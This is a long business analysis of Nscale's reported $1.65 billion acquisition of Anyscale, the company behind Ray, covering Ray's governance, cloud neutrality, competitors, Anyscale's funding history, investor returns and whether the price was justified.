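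The seats belong to individuals, so Nscale isn't buying those votes. Under the published rules, a lead maintainer who left Nscale for a rival would keep the position unless the committee removed them. But the rules don't limit how many members may work for one company. The list doesn't include members' employers, but Liaw co-wrote Anyscale's November 2025 announcement of its private runtime and Wang has worked at Anyscale, so Nscale could end up employing most of the committee.

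Anyscale has promised to "seek to expand project governance". The committee has room for one more member under its limit of seven, and an engineer from Google or Nvidia would be an obvious choice. A new member would add another opinion but wouldn't change who settles disputes. Making an outsider a lead maintainer would be stronger evidence that Anyscale means to share control, but the rules allow no more than three lead maintainers, so one of the founders would have to give up the position.

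No public figure appears to exist for the share of Ray's code that Anyscale's staff write. Anyscale credits engineers from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Red Hat and Alibaba with work over the past year on new chips, scheduling, Kubernetes and a tool called the Ray History Server, but it doesn't say how much they did. Ray's change history is public, but counting changes by company would require working out who employed each contributor at the time, and a one-line correction would count as much as a new scheduler. Anyscale is very likely still the largest contributor. If Nscale moved Anyscale's engineers to other work, Ray would stay free but improve more slowly.

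### Running on other companies' clouds

Anyscale has promised that Ray will stay open, and the licence and the Linux Foundation support that promise. It has also promised that the paid platform will keep running on every major cloud, but that depends on Nscale alone. Nscale plans to join the PyTorch Foundation as a platinum member, which does little to secure the second promise because the foundation has no authority over the platform. Membership also doesn't include a vote on Ray's committee.

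Nscale will have a strong reason to prefer that Anyscale's customers use its own GPUs. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on GPUs from Amazon and pays Anyscale another 10% for software. Nscale would receive $10,000. If the company moved to Nscale's GPUs at the same prices, Nscale would receive $110,000. It could give the software away and still take in ten times as much as before. Some of the extra money would go on electricity and repairs, but Nscale has to pay for its GPUs whether or not anyone rents them.

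Nscale could steer customers toward its own cloud without breaking its promise. BTW Media lists pricing, support, new features and performance tuning as ways to make one cloud the preferred choice while the others remain available. Anyscale's Azure preview already has gaps, which can arise without any intent to steer customers. A company that did want to steer them could keep the promise and still be slow to fill such gaps.

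The platform can also search several providers for available GPUs, and Nscale would own the code that determines which provider it searches first. Nscale's sales team could use the job records that Anyscale receives from customers' clusters on other clouds. Customers' contracts may forbid that, but neither company has published a rule about it or a commitment to offer the same features on every cloud.

 

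For now, fear of losing Anyscale's customers should keep Nscale from pushing them to use its own data centres. Most of them already keep their data with other cloud providers, and moving it takes time and money. Nscale had only five working sites in September 2026, too few to take over much of their work. It also has to stay on good terms with Microsoft, which sells Anyscale's software on Azure and is one of Nscale's two largest customers. The temptation to push customers will grow as Nscale opens more data centres and has to fill them.

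### What rivals could do

In *Nscale Acquires Anyscale*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Patience (2026) asks whether other infrastructure providers will pull back from Anyscale once a competitor owns it. Smaller GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius have the most obvious reason to, since they compete with Nscale directly. A cloud company that distrusted Nscale could start by dropping Anyscale's paid platform and offering free Ray that it manages itself. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already support free Ray, so they would lose little by doing this.

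If Nscale neglected Ray or changed it to favour its own hardware, rivals could fork it, meaning copy the code and develop it separately. They would need a new name, because LF Projects owns the Ray name, but they could keep the same commands so that existing programs still ran. In March 2024, the company behind the Redis database put new versions under a more restrictive licence, and within about two weeks the Linux Foundation launched a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle.

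A company could copy Ray's code in minutes, but maintaining its own version, or fork, would take a team that understands the scheduler, the object store and the many ways Ray can fail. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance all have engineers who have worked on those parts of Ray. These companies would also have to persuade the developers of vLLM, verl and other tools to support the fork, and users would suffer if the two versions diverged. A fork is therefore a last resort, but threatening one is still useful to companies that can't outvote the founders on Ray's committee.

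Patience argues that the purchase gives Nscale no lasting protection from competitors, because anyone can run Ray on another cloud. In Patience's view, the real value lies in Anyscale's engineers and in designing software and hardware together. That seems right about Ray, but it slightly understates the protection Nscale gets from Anyscale's paid platform, which is harder for customers to leave.

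### Designing hardware and software together

The technical argument for the deal is that a scheduler can place work using information about the data centre, such as which GPUs share a rack and which machines have more memory or fail more often. Nscale decides how to arrange its racks and networks, and Anyscale's engineers know what Ray needs from them. Anyscale also says Nscale was among the first to install Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 racks in large numbers.

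Nvidia achieved a gain of this kind without owning Anyscale, using a script to get a 20% speedup on Nemotron 3 Ultra. Google also helped adapt Ray to its TPUs without owning Anyscale.

Anyscale and Nscale could have worked together as partners without merging, but Anyscale doesn't address this option in its case for the merger. It argues that the two companies can achieve more together than either could "by optimizing its layer alone", which is probably true but would also be true of a partnership.

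Ownership has some advantages over a contract. Nscale could show Anyscale's engineers its failure records and its plans for unfinished data centres, which it might not give to a supplier that also works with its competitors. The engineers could then ask for changes before builders install the racks. Ownership also removes what economists call the hold-up problem. If an independent Anyscale spent a year fitting its software to Nscale's machines, Nscale could demand a lower price because the work would be worth little to anyone else. Anyscale might foresee this and decide not to do the work.

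The hold-up problem is less serious because most of Nscale's hardware comes from Nvidia, which sells the same racks to other clouds. An improvement for the GB300 would therefore be useful to many of Anyscale's customers. If Anyscale puts such improvements into free Ray, as it has promised to do with at least some of them, Nscale's competitors will get them too. Each improvement can either give Nscale an exclusive advantage or make Ray better for everyone.

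It is also unclear how much of any gain Nscale would keep. A 10% improvement across its 25,000 working GPUs would be equivalent to adding 2,500 GPUs, worth about $66 million a year at $3 an hour each. But a customer who rents by the hour and finishes sooner pays Nscale less. To profit, Nscale would have to charge more for faster machines, charge for finished work, or fill the free hours with new customers. The companies have published no test of their combined system. A convincing test would run the same job on the same type of GPU at Nscale and at another cloud, and compare the waiting time, the share of time the GPUs were busy and the cost of the finished work.

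### The earlier partnership with Lightning AI

Nscale had already tried offering another company's software on its own machines. On 11 June 2025, Nscale (2025) announced a partnership with Lightning AI, the company behind PyTorch Lightning, a free tool for organising training programs. Lightning AI supplied an online workspace for building and deploying models, while Nscale supplied the GPUs, a service for running models, Kubernetes, and a version of Slurm that accounted for the layout of the machines. They planned to open their joint AI Studio to customers in the third quarter of 2025.

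They described the result as a "fully integrated end-to-end AI platform", and neither had to buy the other to create it. Thirteen months later, Payne said that Anyscale would complete Nscale's platform. Lightning AI concentrates on the developer's workspace and Anyscale on spreading work over many machines, but a customer could have used either to prepare a model and put it into service.

Nscale didn't mention Lightning AI when it announced the Anyscale deal, and neither partner seems to have published figures on how many customers used the studio. If the studio sold poorly, Nscale may have concluded that a partnership wasn't enough. It may equally have wanted Anyscale's engineers and customers, which a partnership would not have given it. Still, the 2025 agreement shows that Nscale could offer something similar, including scheduling suited to its hardware, without a takeover.

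Lightning AI also has a connection to the PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts Ray. When TFiR interviewed Lightning AI's chief technology officer, Luca Antiga, about Ray's move, it introduced him as head of the foundation's technical advisory council. Under Ray's own rules, that council has no vote on Ray, so the connection is unlikely to affect Nscale much.

### Customers beyond Microsoft and Anthropic

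Nscale's commercial reasons are easier to accept than its technical ones. It had $103.4 billion in customer commitments at the end of August 2026, of which Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for up to $88.4 billion, or about 85%. Dina reports from the amended prospectus that the total had risen to $105.8 billion by 12 November. The two companies' share would then have been about 84% if their agreements hadn't changed.

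The Anthropic agreements came after the Anyscale announcement, so they can't explain it. Without them, Nscale's August total would have been $58.8 billion, with up to $43.8 billion of it from Microsoft. Nscale was therefore probably relying on one customer for about three-quarters of its commitments when it agreed to buy Anyscale, which gave it good reason to look for others.

These commitments are also far from becoming income. Only about $6.4 billion of the November total came from active contracts. Nscale still has to build most of the capacity, and Rijo notes that Nscale had no committed financing for the Anthropic project when it filed in September. A delay at one site could hold back a large part of its expected revenue. A few hundred business customers would be less likely to all run into trouble at once.

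Such customers may also be more profitable. Microsoft can compare the hourly price of identical GPUs from several suppliers and is large enough to bargain. A hospital group that wants to process scans also needs someone to run the software, and will find it harder to compare prices. Nscale named healthcare, online shopping and robotics as fields where it hopes to sell the combined service. It already offers managed versions of Kubernetes and Slurm, but customers need fairly skilled engineers to use either well.

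Spotify's GPU use is estimated at $36 million a year. Nscale would need about 56 customers of that size on five-year contracts to add $10 billion in commitments. But only eleven or twelve such customers would match the $307.5 million in revenue Nscale expected for the first nine months of 2026, over the same period. Those eleven or twelve would need about 16,000 GPUs, nearly two-thirds of the number Nscale had in service in September.

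Nscale has to borrow heavily, and lenders like long contracts with customers as rich as Microsoft because they can be fairly sure of getting their money back. Smaller customers who can shut down their clusters at any time do little to help finance a building that will take two years to finish. Anyscale's customers could make Nscale's income more varied, but Nscale will still need its giant contracts to pay for construction.

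### Whether the largest tenants need Anyscale

Anyscale's software may make no difference to most of the capacity Nscale has promised. Microsoft's engineers can already repair Ray themselves, and a company that trains models on Anthropic's scale has its own engineers to manage its clusters. Microsoft and Anthropic are both renting machines from Nscale and are unlikely to want a workspace and dashboards too. Anyscale's engineers might still help Nscale find faults in a large cluster before a customer starts using it.

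Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, is a more likely customer. It agreed in August to rent up to 100,000 GPUs, and Nscale is taking a stake in the company as part of the deal, according to Deutscher. Robots produce a lot of video, which Ray Data is well suited to processing, and both Bedrock Robotics and Torc already use Anyscale. But neither Figure AI nor Nscale has announced a plan for Figure AI to use Anyscale, and the cost could be a problem. At $3 an hour, 100,000 GPUs would cost $2.6 billion a year, so a 10% software fee would be about $263 million. Figure AI would surely negotiate a discount. For the full fee, it could instead hire more than 800 engineers at $300,000 each, four times as many people as Anyscale employs.

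## Anyscale's funding and the reported price

Investors had put just under $260 million into Anyscale before Nscale agreed to buy it, and the last valuation Anyscale announced was $1 billion. If Bloomberg's unnamed source is right, Nscale agreed to pay about $1.65 billion, well above both figures. Anyscale's earliest backers have probably done well out of the sale. But most of the money came in during 2021 and 2022, much of it from existing shareholders, and it may have earned less than it would have in a stock market index fund.

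### Four rounds of investment

Anyscale announced four sales of shares to investors:

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2019 | Series A | $20.6 million | Andreessen Horowitz | Not disclosed |
| 21 October 2020 | Series B | $40 million | NEA | Not disclosed |
| 8 December 2021 | Series C | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz and Addition | $1 billion |
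| 23 August 2022 | Series C, continued | $99 million | Addition and Intel Capital | Not disclosed |
| Total | | $259.6 million | | |

The reported totals match this list. VentureBeat reported a total of $60.6 million after the 2020 round, and SiliconANGLE's *Anyscale raises $100M and launches distributed, multicloud application development platform* (2021) reported $160.6 million after the next one. The totals therefore don't include any earlier investment that Anyscale hadn't announced. Anyscale seems to have announced no further round in the four years before the sale.

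Nishihara (2020), in *Anyscale Announces $40M in Series B Funding Led by NEA*, wrote that the hosted version of Ray was in private testing and would open to everyone in the first half of 2021. It opened in December 2021, on the day Anyscale (2021) announced the $1 billion valuation, so investors were valuing a company whose main product had only just gone on general sale. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz spoke of a "$13 trillion market opportunity in AI", but that figure has little bearing on how much Anyscale could charge for running Ray.

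By 2022 Anyscale had a paid service for investors to judge. Nishihara told The Wall Street Journal that the service had attracted the investors behind the extra $99 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). Intel Capital and Addition led the investment, and Foundation Capital joined them. Andreessen Horowitz and NEA, which led the first two rounds, are not in the list of participants. Intel, whose engineers were early users of Ray, took part in all four rounds through Intel Capital.

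Anyscale called the $99 million additional Series C funding, which usually means similar terms to the original round. Technology shares had fallen sharply in the meantime, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, was about a fifth lower than in December 2021. A start-up that raises its valuation in a falling market has good reason to publicise it, and Anyscale didn't announce an increase. The calculations below assume that it sold the 2022 shares at the 2021 price, which is a guess.

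### From $1 billion to $1.65 billion

The reported price is 1.65 times the 2021 valuation. Spread over the 4.6 years between the two announcements, that is growth of about 11% a year:

1.65^(1/4.64) ≈ 1.114

The growth rate depends on whether the $1 billion valuation included the $100 million that investors were adding (post-money) or left it out (pre-money), which Anyscale didn't specify. If it was pre-money, the company was worth $1.1 billion after the round, and the growth falls to about 9% a year. Investors added another $99 million in 2022, so some of the increase in Anyscale's value since 2021 is cash that shareholders paid in rather than a gain on their investment.

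The Nasdaq 100 rose by more than Anyscale's valuation. The index stood at about 16,400 on the day of the 2021 announcement and had reached 29,732 by 18 September 2026, the later figure coming from 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026). That is a rise of 81%, or about 13% a year before dividends. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anyscale because the September date is seven weeks after the deal, but the index would have had to be 9% below its September level on 30 July for the two gains to match.

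December 2021 was also close to a peak in technology shares, so measuring from then makes the index's return look worse. The index was a much better alternative for anyone who invested in August 2022, when the Nasdaq 100 was at about 12,900. It has since risen to 2.3 times that level.

### What investors might receive

An 11% annual rise in the value of a company is not an 11% return for its shareholders. When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. Suppose an investor paid $10 million for 1% of Anyscale in December 2021, counting the new money in the valuation:

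| Shares issued after December 2021 | Investor's stake in July 2026 | Value at $1.65 billion | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $16.5 million | 11.4% |
| $99 million of shares in 2022, at the 2021 price | 0.91% | $15.0 million | 9.2% |
| The same, plus 10% more shares for staff | 0.83% | $13.6 million | 6.9% |

The last line is the most realistic because start-ups pay employees partly in shares, though the 10% figure is invented. The same $10 million in the Nasdaq 100 would have grown to about $18 million by September. Venture capital funds aim to beat the market by a wide margin because they tie up clients' money for years and take large risks with it, and this investment probably fell short of that goal.

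Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before founders and employees receive anything. Under the most common terms, each investor chooses between getting their money back and taking a percentage of the sale price. At $1.65 billion, an investor who had bought at the 2021 price would take the percentage, so the right to repayment would make no difference. It would matter to the 2022 investors only if they had paid much more than the 2021 price. If they had invested at a valuation of $2 billion, for example, their $99 million would have bought just under 5%, worth about $82 million in the sale, so they would ask for their $99 million back.

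Some investors negotiate better terms, which give them their original money back plus a percentage of what is left. Anyscale hasn't published its terms, but if all its investors had these, they would first take $259.6 million, and everyone would then share the remaining $1.39 billion. A founder with 5% of the company would receive $69.5 million instead of $82.5 million.

The price is also about 6.4 times the $259.6 million raised, but the investors' return would be lower because the founders and staff own part of the company. If investors hold half, they would receive $825 million between them, or 3.2 times what they paid in.

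Returns vary widely around that average. Suppose Andreessen Horowitz and the other 2019 investors bought 20% of Anyscale for their $20.6 million, and later share issues reduced this to 12%. They would receive $198 million, nearly ten times their money. But Anyscale raised more than three-quarters of the $259.6 million in 2021 and 2022, and on the assumptions in the table, that money has grown by less than half.

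### Payment in cash or in Nscale shares

These calculations all assume that the $1.65 billion is paid in cash. If Anyscale's owners receive Nscale shares instead, the value depends on what those shares are worth. Nscale was valued at $14.6 billion in its March funding round, which Nscale (2026) called the largest Series C in European history. At that valuation, $1.65 billion of new shares would make up 10.2% of the enlarged company. At the $35 billion valuation that Nscale reportedly wanted for its stock market listing, they would make up 4.5%.

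The sellers would prefer the lower valuation. If they received 10.2% of Nscale and it then listed at $35 billion, their stake would be worth about $2.9 billion. This is 10.2% of the $28.6 billion that remains after subtracting $3 billion raised in the listing and $3.36 billion from the private financing in September. If Nscale's share price instead fell to half its March level, their stake would be worth $825 million.

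Holders of ordinary Nscale shares also face dilution from the September investors, whose notes convert into shares at a discount to the listing price. Stanciuc describes the discount as a double-digit percentage, which means at least 10%. At 10%, $3.36 billion of notes would convert into shares worth $3.73 billion. The other shareholders would bear the difference of about $370 million, including about $37 million for Anyscale's former owners if they held a tenth of the company.

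Rijo reports that nearly all of Nscale's shareholders are expected to accept a lock-up, a promise not to sell their shares for 180 days after the listing. If Nscale lists in March 2027, Anyscale's owners would have to wait until September to sell, more than a year after they agreed to the deal.

There are few clues to how Nscale would pay. Latham & Watkins (2026) names two capital markets partners among the lawyers who advised Nscale on the purchase. Nscale would need such lawyers to issue shares to Anyscale's owners, but it would also need them to describe the purchase in its prospectus, so their involvement is only weak evidence of payment in shares. Nscale could pay in cash, since it had $3.58 billion on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). But spending nearly half of that on software would leave much less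 for the many data centres it has to build, so a mixture of cash and shares seems most likely.

The reported price may also include money that won't go to Anyscale's shareholders. Buyers of software companies often set aside part of the price to persuade employees to stay. If $150 million of the $1.65 billion were set aside this way, shareholders would receive $1.5 billion, or 1.5 times the 2021 valuation.

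### Fast growth from an unknown base

Buyers often judge the price of a software company by dividing it by a year's revenue. Anyscale has never published the figure this requires, only the growth of more than 70% in one quarter. The following amounts are invented, to illustrate how much the missing number matters:

| Anyscale's annual revenue, if it were | Price divided by revenue | Addition to Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 |
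|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 66 | 6% |
| $50 million | 33 | 12% |
| $100 million | 16.5 | 24% |

Other companies' valuations give a rough idea of what multiple of revenue is normal. Sacra's *$250M/year Databricks for AI agents* puts Datadog, a large listed company whose software monitors other programs, at about 23 times its revenue. ClickHouse is more like Anyscale because it develops a free database and sells a hosted version. Sacra puts it at about 94 times, dividing its January 2026 valuation of $15 billion by its annual revenue of $160 million at the end of 2025. ClickHouse's revenue had reached an estimated $250 million by May, which would lower the multiple to 60 at the same valuation.

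A price of $1.65 billion would imply revenue of about $72 million at Datadog's multiple, and $18 million or $28 million at ClickHouse's two multiples. So Anyscale could be a small company that sold for an ordinary start-up price or a medium-sized one that sold rather cheaply.

The growth figure makes the calculation even less certain. Growing 70% a quarter for a year would multiply revenue more than eightfold, but one quarter's growth doesn't reliably predict the next three. A single large customer can cause such a jump by starting a big training run, and revenue can fall again when the run ends. Because Anyscale charges for machine time, its revenue is more likely to swing like this than that of a company selling annual subscriptions.

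A quarter of fast growth also lets a company honestly state its annual revenue in two ways. Suppose Anyscale earned $8 million, $9 million and $10 million in three successive quarters and then $17 million in the quarter it publicized. Its revenue over the year would be $44 million, and the price would be 37.5 times that. If it instead multiplied the latest quarter by four, as start-ups often do, its annual revenue would be $68 million and the multiple would be about 24.

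Some of Anyscale's revenue goes to the cloud companies that supply its machines. When a customer rents an A100 machine from Anyscale for $4.96 an hour, perhaps $3.50 goes to the supplier. If Anyscale had $50 million in revenue and $20 million of it came from such rentals, about $14 million would go to suppliers. Nscale would then be paying 33 times Anyscale's total revenue, but 46 times the $36 million that remained. This doesn't apply to revenue from customers who use their own cloud accounts. Nscale might also be able to keep some of the $14 million by supplying the machines itself.

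### CoreWeave and other buyers

CoreWeave, one of Nscale's main competitors, made a similar purchase in March 2025, the month it went public. It agreed to buy Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine learning experiments. The Information reported a price of $1.7 billion. Weights & Biases had raised about $250 million, and investors had valued it at $1.25 billion in 2023. At that price, CoreWeave paid about 6.8 times the money raised and 1.4 times the last valuation, compared with 6.4 and 1.65 times for Anyscale.

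These ratios are so close that Nscale and Anyscale may well have used the earlier deal as a guide, since bankers routinely cite such precedents when they advise on a price. The similarity doesn't show that the price is fair, because CoreWeave might have overpaid too.

In 2023 Databricks, where Stoica is also executive chairman, agreed to buy MosaicML, whose software helped companies train their own language models, in a deal it valued at about $1.3 billion, including payments to keep staff. MosaicML had around 60 employees and reportedly about $20 million in annual revenue, so Databricks paid some 65 times revenue and more than $20 million per employee. Nscale is paying about $8.25 million for each of Anyscale's 200 employees. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among different jobs, for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's work was much closer to Anyscale's than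 Weights & Biases' was, and it cost less than half as much.

Patience also cites the 2026 purchase of Mirantis, a cloud software company, by IREN, which rents out GPUs. The Next Web describes the Anyscale deal as part of a "land grab" among neoclouds. If several neoclouds want a software business and few good ones are for sale, sellers can ask for more. Anyscale hired Qatalyst Partners, a bank known for selling technology companies, which would have known who else might be interested. Neither side has said whether anyone made a rival offer.

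Patience also suggested that the undisclosed terms probably put the deal below the major thresholds for competition reviews. That doesn't fit the reported price. US law generally requires companies to notify the authorities of purchases worth more than about $130 million, and the reported price is more than ten times that. Notification is routine, and regulators let most deals proceed.

### What $1.65 billion means to Nscale

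Nscale's own finances are on such a scale that the price looks large beside some of them and small beside others:

| Nscale's finances | Amount | Anyscale's price as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, March 2026 | $14.6 billion | 11% |
| Valuation reportedly sought in the listing | $35 billion | 5% |
| Net loss, January to September 2026 | $1.69 billion | 98% |
| Cash, 30 September 2026 | $3.58 billion | 46% |
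| Total debt, 30 September 2026 | $5.52 billion | 30% |

Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of the year and another $672 million in the third quarter, so it is paying roughly as much for Anyscale as it lost in those nine months. The September figures are preliminary and had not been reviewed by Nscale's auditor, but they leave little doubt that losses were growing.

About half of the nine-month loss came from running the business, based on the operating loss of $837.5 million reported by EconoTimes. The rest of such a loss typically includes interest and non-cash changes in the estimated value of convertible notes. The operating figures are still poor. According to Rijo's account of the prospectus, Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million in the first half and direct costs of $189.6 million before depreciation, or $1.35 for each dollar of sales.

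According to Dina, Nscale owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June 2026, and its debt then grew fortyfold in the following quarter, when it agreed to buy Anyscale. The September notes probably account for a large part of the increase, and they will stop being debt if they convert into shares. No public information connects the borrowing to Anyscale. Nscale's main expense is construction, and its campus for Anthropic alone needs at least $30 billion more, about 18 times what Anyscale would cost.

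### The case that Nscale paid too much

If a GPU costs $50,000 to install, including its share of the servers and network, Nscale could have bought 33,000 GPUs for the same $1.65 billion, more than the 25,000 it had in service in September. Rented out around the clock at $3 an hour each, they would bring in about $867 million a year before electricity and other costs. Anyscale's revenue is almost certainly a small fraction of that. A good software business should hold its value longer than GPUs, which lose theirs within a few years, but the revenue gap is very wide. The comparison is weaker if Nscale is paying in shares, which are harder to use to buy chips, though it could have sold the same shares to investors and spent the proceeds.

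Nscale will also need a lot of new business to justify the price. To earn 10% a year on $1.65 billion, it needs an extra $165 million in annual profit. If it charged customers a software fee of 10% of their GPU spending, and the whole fee were profit, those customers would have to spend $1.65 billion a year. That would take about 46 companies that use GPUs on Spotify's scale. If the customers moved to Nscale's own machines, and Nscale made another 30% of their spending in profit, 11 or 12 such companies would be enough. The price makes much more sense if Anyscale's customers move to Nscale, but both companies have promised not to require them to.

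Nscale could also have hired its own engineers, but not 200 with the same experience of Ray, because most people with that experience already work at Anyscale. At $300,000 each, 200 engineers would cost $60 million a year, so the price would cover a team of Anyscale's size for more than 27 years.

### The case that Nscale got a bargain

The growth rate is the best argument for the price. Even if the 70% quarter was a fluke, growth of 20% a quarter would take annual revenue from $50 million to $215 million in two years. The price would then be less than eight times revenue, which is cheap for a company growing at that speed.

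Anyscale's customers may also stay longer than customers who rent GPUs by the hour, because leaving would mean retesting their data pipelines and access controls, as BTW Media points out. A dollar of Anyscale's revenue should therefore be worth more than a dollar of Nscale's, especially since Nscale has been losing money.

Investors still put a much higher price on Nscale's revenue. Nscale took in about $167 million in the third quarter, or $668 million at an annual rate, so a valuation of $35 billion would be 52 times revenue. Most of that valuation reflects contracts for data centres that Nscale has yet to build. If Nscale is paying with its own shares at anything like that valuation, it is using highly valued shares to buy a business that may be cheaper relative to its sales. The purchase would cover its cost on paper if it led investors to value Nscale about 5% more highly, as a company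 that sells software as well as renting out GPUs.

### Why the owners may have accepted

Anyscale's owners knew its revenue when they agreed to sell. If the company had been earning $100 million a year and expected to keep growing by close to 70% a quarter, investors might have valued it at 60 times revenue, as they did ClickHouse, which would have been $6 billion. The owners would then have had little reason to accept $1.65 billion. Most likely, revenue was well below $100 million, or the founders and investors didn't expect to repeat the last quarter's growth.

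They may also have needed money. Anyscale had gone almost four years without announcing a new investment. At $300,000 per employee, a staff of 200 would cost $60 million a year, or $240 million over four years, which is close to everything the company had ever raised. Anyscale was smaller for part of that time, pays some of its staff Indian salaries and had revenue, so it can't have spent that much. But it probably had to choose between selling the company and asking investors for more.

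Payment in shares would complicate this explanation. If Nscale offered shares at the March valuation, Anyscale's owners could reasonably have expected them to double in value at the listing, and $1.65 billion would understate the value they expected to receive. The listing has since been delayed, so accepting shares on that basis looks like a worse decision now than it did in July.

On the evidence available, Nscale agreed to pay a high price for the business Anyscale had in July 2026, and Anyscale would need several years of fast growth to justify it. That judgement could change if Anyscale's accounts are published, which Nscale's delayed listing makes slightly more likely. US rules require a company selling shares to the public to publish the accounts of a business it is buying if that business is large enough. The threshold is generally half of the buyer's size on certain measures, but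 it drops to a fifth 75 days after the purchase closes. One measure compares the price with the buyer's total assets, so $1.65 billion would cross the lower threshold if Nscale had less than $8.25 billion in assets. If the purchase closes at the end of December, the 75 days will end in mid-March, when Nscale is now expected to list.
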